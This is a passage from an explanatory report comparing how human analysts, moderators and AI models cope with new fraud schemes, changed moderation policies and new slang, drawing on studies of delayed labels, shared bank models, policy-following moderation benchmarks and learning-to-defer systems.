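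Findings from 100 cards a day were more useful than instant labels for every payment, partly because the findings came from cards that already looked risky. A model has to tell such cards apart to pick the top 100. The model with instant labels also used only the latest 15 days of data, compared with 30 days of findings. In a similar test with a seven-day delay, the researchers measured how well each model ranked all payments. The model with instant labels did better, with an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.87 for the one that used only findings. Analysts' findings are therefore a great help with frauds that resemble known ones, but much less help with a scam whose payments look safe.

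The researchers also created sudden changes by joining months that weren't consecutive. The share of fraudulent cards among those checked fell by 12.5% from the first month to the second for the model with late labels, and by 7.7% for the averaged pair. These figures measure the loss over a whole month, so they don't give a recovery time.

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues suggest that hiring more analysts would improve the model by giving it more findings to learn from. When analysts checked 300 cards a day instead of 100, the averaged pair's score rose from 0.40 to 0.48, where 1 is the best possible result for that number of checks. But the model that used only late labels, and had no special access to the findings, also improved, from 0.26 to 0.35. Most of the improvement therefore probably came from how the score is calculated, since it's easier to find most of the fraudulent cards in 300 checks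 than to pick 100 cards that are all fraudulent.

Other studies find modest gains from retraining. Several of them, and most of the moderation studies below, use a score called $F_1$. If $P$ is the share of flagged cases that deserved a flag and $R$ is the share of bad cases that the model flagged, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026), the $F_1$ score of a fraud detector that nobody retrained fell from 0.27 to 0.20 over four periods. $F_1$ combines precision (the share of flagged cases that are fraud) and recall (the share of fraud cases that are flagged), so a model that flags everything scores low despite perfect recall. Retraining kept the score 6.4% to 9.5% higher, or only about 0.02 points, and performance still declined. Fraud also became rarer during the test, which tends to lower precision even if a model hasn't changed.

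In a neighbouring field, a detector of malicious web domains performed well for longer without retraining. *MANTIS* (2025) reports that the detector's precision ($P$ in the formula) stayed within 3% of its original level for three weeks. The team still retrains it daily because they have the resources to, and they advise others to retrain at least every two weeks.

Some fraud models don't have a retraining system. *ChequeMark* (2026) describes a model for catching fraudulent business deposits, but only proposes a system for retraining it. An alarm would go off when performance fell, managers would approve the retraining, and the model would learn from the latest 12 months of labelled data. If a new scam had started a month earlier, only about a twelfth of that data would date from after it began.

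None of these fraud studies compares analysts with a model on the same new scam. This would be hard to do with a bank's ordinary records, because the analyst's verdict usually counts as the correct answer. In a fair test, the analyst and the model would both judge the payment before anyone phoned the customer.

### Knowing whether the model still works

Late labels also make it hard to decide how much to trust a model today. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proves that a bank can't work out the current error rate of its automatic decisions from past labels alone. Until the first labels for recent payments arrive, two banks could have identical records even if every recent payment the model approved was honest at one bank and part of a new scam at the other. The first weeks of the safe-account scam were a milder version of this problem.

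The bank therefore has to assume a limit on how fast things can change. In Deng's method, analysts check a random sample of the payments that the model would have handled alone. The bank lets the model continue only if

$$U + L \times \text{age} \le \alpha,$$

where $U$ is a cautious estimate of the error rate in the sample, $L$ is the fastest daily rise in errors that the bank considers possible, "age" is the average age of the checked cases, and $\alpha$ is the highest error rate that the bank will accept.

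Suppose the bank accepts a fraud rate of 1% among approved payments and assumes that the rate can rise by 0.01 percentage points a day. If the checked cases are 60 days old on average, possible change uses up 0.6 points, so $U$ can be no higher than 0.4%. To be 95% sure of that, the analysts would have to check about 750 random payments and find no fraud. If they phone customers and the cases are only five days old, $U$ can be 0.95%, and about 315 clean checks are enough. At 100 days old, no number of checks would do. (This leaves out an adjustment that Deng makes for repeating the test many times.)

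These checks take up analysts' time, which automation was supposed to save. Deng tested the method on three sets of financial records, assuming no drift. The model could decide 67% to 84% of cases, but analysts still had to review 24% to 46% because they also checked some of the model's decisions. Checking too few cases delayed automation, while checking too many overloaded the analysts. In a real bank, allowing for drift would make automation harder to justify.

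### One model for many banks

If many banks use the same fraud model, a gang can test payments at one bank and then use the ones that work at all the others. Searching for a weakness takes the same effort as it would if each bank had its own model, but the reward is several times larger. But banks that pool their cases also spot the scam sooner. Which effect matters more depends partly on how quickly payments are labeled as fraudulent.

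Suppose there are ten banks. Each bank the gang can fool gets one case a day, and a model needs 50 labelled cases to learn the scam. If each bank has its own model, the scam gets past only three of the ten. The table counts bank-days of exposure, so three banks exposed for ten days would count as 30. All the numbers are invented.

| Arrangement | Banks exposed | Bank-days, labels after 8 weeks | Bank-days, labels the same day |
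|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models, no sharing | 3 | 318 | 150 |
| One shared model, pooled cases | 10 | 610 | 50 |
| Separate models, pooled cases | 3 | 218 | 50 |

A fraud model shared by ten banks is the worst choice when labels take eight weeks to arrive, because a gang can attack all ten banks for that long before anyone finds out. If labels arrive instantly, the shared model does much better than separate models that share nothing. The best arrangement overall is to keep the models different and share the warnings, though this assumes that cases from one bank are useful to another bank's model, which won't always be true.

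The BIS Innovation Hub's *Identifying financial crime patterns in real-time retail payment systems*, a 2025 project with the Bank of England, tested a similar arrangement. The team simulated 1.8 million accounts at eight banks, and criminals using ten kinds of money-laundering scheme. The models learned from examples of seven kinds, and the other three served as new schemes. Each model flagged the 1% of accounts it scored as riskiest.

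| | Known schemes | New schemes |
|---|---|---|
| Banks' own models | 52% | 33% |
| Payment network's model | 48% | 31% |
| Banks' models with the network's score as an extra input | 57% | 41% |

The percentages are the shares of criminal accounts each approach found. The network had data on money moving between banks but little information about the customers, so its model did slightly worse than the banks' models. Adding its model's score to what the banks already knew helped most with new schemes. A gang that learned to evade the network's model would still have to get past each bank's model.

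Labels from old schemes also helped detect new ones. The network's model, which had learned from labelled examples, found 31% of the accounts in new schemes, while software that looked for anything unusual found 5%. So when a scheme changes, a fraud model can still use what it learned from old schemes, provided that the new one has something in common with them. The network still depends on the banks' investigators to report whether its warnings were right.

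This is good evidence for sharing information, but it is little evidence about speed. The data are synthetic, and the "new" schemes were ones the researchers had left out of the training data, not ones criminals had invented to get around the model. The researchers also didn't include analysts in the simulation or measure how long anyone took to recover.

### From months to hours

In August 2023, OpenAI claimed that using GPT-4 for moderation could cut the time needed to revise a content policy "from months to hours". According to SiliconANGLE (2023), the months include training the moderators, collecting feedback on whether the rule works, and correcting it by hand, so the claim compares more than how long people and a model take to learn a new rule.

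GPT-4 shortened this cycle because people could use it to test draft policies. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Proposes Using GPT-4 for Content Moderation*, the model applies a draft policy to some examples, and people compare its decisions with their own. Where the decisions differ, they look for an ambiguity in the policy, clarify it, and test again.

Reading a changed policy is a small part of the time that either people or a model need to adopt it. Meta's policy has about 26,000 words, which a person reading 240 words a minute could finish in under two hours. One changed rule might take a minute. Checking whether everybody understands the rule in the same way takes much longer, and using a model doesn't remove that step. If a specialist labels 200 posts to test a new instruction, at one a minute, the test takes over three hours. "Hours" is therefore a believable figure for a careful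 change to a model's instructions, even though the model can follow the new text at once.

The claim also didn't cover the quality of the decisions. Semafor's *Can ChatGPT become a content moderator* reports that OpenAI found its method less effective than experienced moderators but better than lightly trained ones. A new rule might temporarily bring experienced moderators closer to the level of lightly trained ones, which would favour the model. But the comparison didn't follow moderators through a rule change, so we don't know how much their performance drops or for how long.

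### The same picture under different rules

*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing this by showing models the same image under different written policies. A policy for medical education might allow a picture with nudity, while one for a family website might forbid it. The experiment combined 265 images and 28 policies into 2,000 cases.

A model that ignores the policy and looks only at the image can still get about half the cases right. The researchers therefore also tested pairs of cases with the same image but different correct answers, and gave credit only if the model got both right. They trained their own model, PolicyShiftGuard, on policies like those in the first column of the table. The second column shows results on policies they kept out of training.

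| | Accuracy, familiar policies | Accuracy, new policies | Both answers in a pair right |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 88% | 90% | not reported |
| PolicyShiftGuard (larger version) | 86% | 70% | 72% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 78% | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67% | 69% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61% | 54% | 19% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 52% | 51% | 2% |

People did best, and they did about equally well on familiar and new policies. PolicyShiftGuard nearly matched them on the familiar policies but scored 16 points lower on the new ones. Its extra training was a bit like an expert's experience, in that it became less useful when the rules changed. The general models had no special training on either set of policies, so they had less of an advantage to lose. Llama Guard 4, a model built to detect unsafe content, almost never changed its answer when the policy changed.

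These results do favour people, but they are limited evidence about late 2026. The general models are older than today's leaders, and several were small or mid-sized versions. The human reviewers worked on the project, which probably made them better at this task than a typical moderator. The answer key was also imperfect, because reviewers judged only 95% of the cases they audited to be acceptable.

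The test also gave everyone a complete policy and didn't require people to unlearn a rule they had applied for years. PolicyShiftGuard took 0.16 seconds per image and Gemini about six seconds, so even the slower model could review many old decisions on the day a policy changed. But if a company needs 90% accuracy, a model that is right 78% of the time hasn't recovered from the change, however fast it is.

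### Policy-reading models on a real platform

Other tests use a single fixed policy, so they measure accuracy but not adaptation. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) gave models the written policy of the social network Bluesky. On 1,000 random posts, the best model, Gemini 3.5, had an $F_1$ of 0.60, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky's own mix of software and human moderators.

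Every post that Bluesky's system flagged in this sample broke the rules, but the system missed almost nine in ten of the rule-breaking posts. Gemini caught two thirds of them, but only 55% of its flags were correct. Bluesky gets roughly 3.7 million posts a day. At the rates in this sample, Gemini would flag about 120,000 of those, around 55,000 of them wrongly. These figures are rough because only about 27 of the 1,000 posts in the sample broke the rules.

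This study doesn't compare a model with trained moderators. Software makes most of Bluesky's decisions about sexual and graphic images, and people handle categories such as threats and intolerance. Many of the posts the system missed may never have reached a person. The researchers themselves decided which posts broke the rules.

The study's most useful result for a changing policy may be that Gemini did about as well with the written policy (0.60) as with examples of earlier decisions (0.59). Using examples took about three times as long and cost about three times as much. Examples should also go out of date when a rule changes, because each one shows how somebody applied the old rule. A company can edit a sentence in a policy in a minute, but it would have to find and relabel every example that the sentence affects. The study didn't change the policy, so this is an inference.

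Adding specific rules and exceptions to the short definitions roughly halved the number of posts that models flagged and raised $F_1$ by up to 25%. If a company gives a model only a one-line version of a new rule, the model will therefore probably apply it too broadly.

Models with specialised safety training were again hard to steer. Llama Guard had an $F_1$ of 0.14, compared with 0.44 for the general model it came from, and giving it the full policy didn't close the gap. Majumdar et al. and Song et al. found the same problem in different tests, so the evidence for it is fairly convincing. A company that expects its rules to change often should probably avoid a model trained on one fixed definition of what is unsafe.

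OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is meant to avoid this by reading the policy each time. In *BELLS-O* (2026), its 20-billion-parameter version caught between 71% and 99% of harmful AI-written outputs, depending on the type of harm. The average across the 11 types was 89%, compared with 74% for omni-moderation, OpenAI's classifier with fixed categories. A model could raise these detection rates by also flagging more harmless text. The rates also don't measure how the model performs after somebody edits the policy, or how it compares with trained moderators.

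Consistency is harder to judge than accuracy. On posts that Bluesky had already moderated, two open models usually gave the same answer, with an agreement score of 0.78, where 1 is perfect. When they disagreed, they tended to cite different parts of the policy. One model never cited about half of the 177 rules. Many of those rules may not have applied, so this doesn't prove that the model ignored them, but a company that changes a rarely used rule shouldn't assume that the model will apply the change.

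A single model can also misread a rule the same way for every post, so its consistency is reassuring only if someone has checked a sample of its decisions against the rule's intended meaning.

### New slang and local events

Sometimes language changes while the policy stays the same. Suppose a town's football club loses a match because of one player's mistake, and by the evening people are using that player's shirt number as an insult against the player's ethnic group. The rule against ethnic insults already covers these posts, but a model given the rule still doesn't recognize the number as an insult.

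As with fraud, somebody has to discover the new pattern. A moderator who lives in the town may understand the first post, while a model may have to wait for a news article or user report that explains it. People would have the advantage for the first hours or days. After that, one sentence in the model's instructions could be enough for it to apply the explanation to every post on the site, including old ones.

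Only people who know the place have this advantage, so a moderator on another continent might be no better than the model. A model that reads thousands of posts might also notice a number suddenly appearing next to angry words before any single moderator does. We can't tell from the tests above who would notice first, because Song's policies are mostly in English and concern still images, and none of the tests includes slang that appeared after the models' training. The argument that people have an advantage here is plausible and similar to the one about tacit knowledge, but it still lacks evidence.

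### Sharing the work as reliability changes

Most companies don't have to choose between people and AI. They can send each case to whichever is more likely to be right, and change the division as circumstances change. Computer scientists call this "learning to defer". In its basic form, the system sends a case $x$ to the expert if

$$P(\text{expert is right} \mid x) \ge P(\text{model is right} \mid x).$$

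If the model assigns an 80% probability to a post being harmless and moderators get posts like it right 90% of the time, a moderator should decide. Most systems that divide decisions this way treat moderators' accuracy as fixed.

Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, do not assume that an expert's reliability is constant. Their system tracks whether the expert's recent answers were right and learns how reliability tends to vary over time. They cite a study of 197 radiologists whose rate of correctly clearing healthy patients fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% later that morning. A system that accounted for this pattern could send radiologists fewer cases as they tired and more after a break.

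In a test on hate speech, the researchers simulated moderators who got steadily worse, warmed up and then tired, or improved with practice. Tracking these changes raised the team's accuracy by 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points, for example from 90.7% to 92.1% when the moderator got steadily worse. Another test used recorded answers from three real people who had labelled everyday images. The gains there were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, though the smallest could easily be due to chance.

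Most of the improvement came from knowing the usual pattern in the expert's accuracy, such as a decline towards the end of a session. Feedback on the expert's latest answers added at most 0.36 points when the expert followed that pattern, and up to 0.58 points when accuracy dropped unexpectedly. The second gain is still small, but an unexpected drop is the closest thing in the experiment to what happens after a new scam or a new rule.

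The experiment kept the task the same throughout. That makes sense for studying tiredness, but a new scam can make the model and the expert worse at the same time. If the model is confident but wrong, as in the safe-account scam, the system lets the model decide on the payment, no matter how well the system tracks the expert's performance.

A second problem is that the system learns about experts only from the cases it sends them. If moderators do badly in the week after a policy change, the system sends them fewer cases, so it has few chances to detect that they have since learned the new policy. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally sending experts cases just to check their performance.

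A company could go further and give a random sample of cases to both human experts and the model. If a platform handles 10,000 posts a day and sends 2% to both a moderator and the model, it gets 200 comparisons a day. A drop in accuracy from 90% to 75% would be obvious within a day if a policy specialist supplied the right answers. A bank could do the same with payments, but if it waited for customers to complain, it would see the drop eight weeks late.

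The company also needs enough reviewers. Wang and Rachev point out that most of this research gives each human review a fixed cost, as if another expert were always available, so the basic formula can send reviewers far more posts than they have time for.

None of these studies measures how long people and models take to recover from the same change. Song's team compared the accuracy of people and models on the same policies but didn't follow either over time, while Dal Pozzolo's team followed models for months without comparing them to people. A company could measure both recovery times by giving people and models the same randomly chosen cases before and after a change. It would also then have a detailed record of each employee's mistakes, and Mou and colleagues warn that employers could use such records to monitor individual workers. They want companies to use the records only to decide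 who gets which case.
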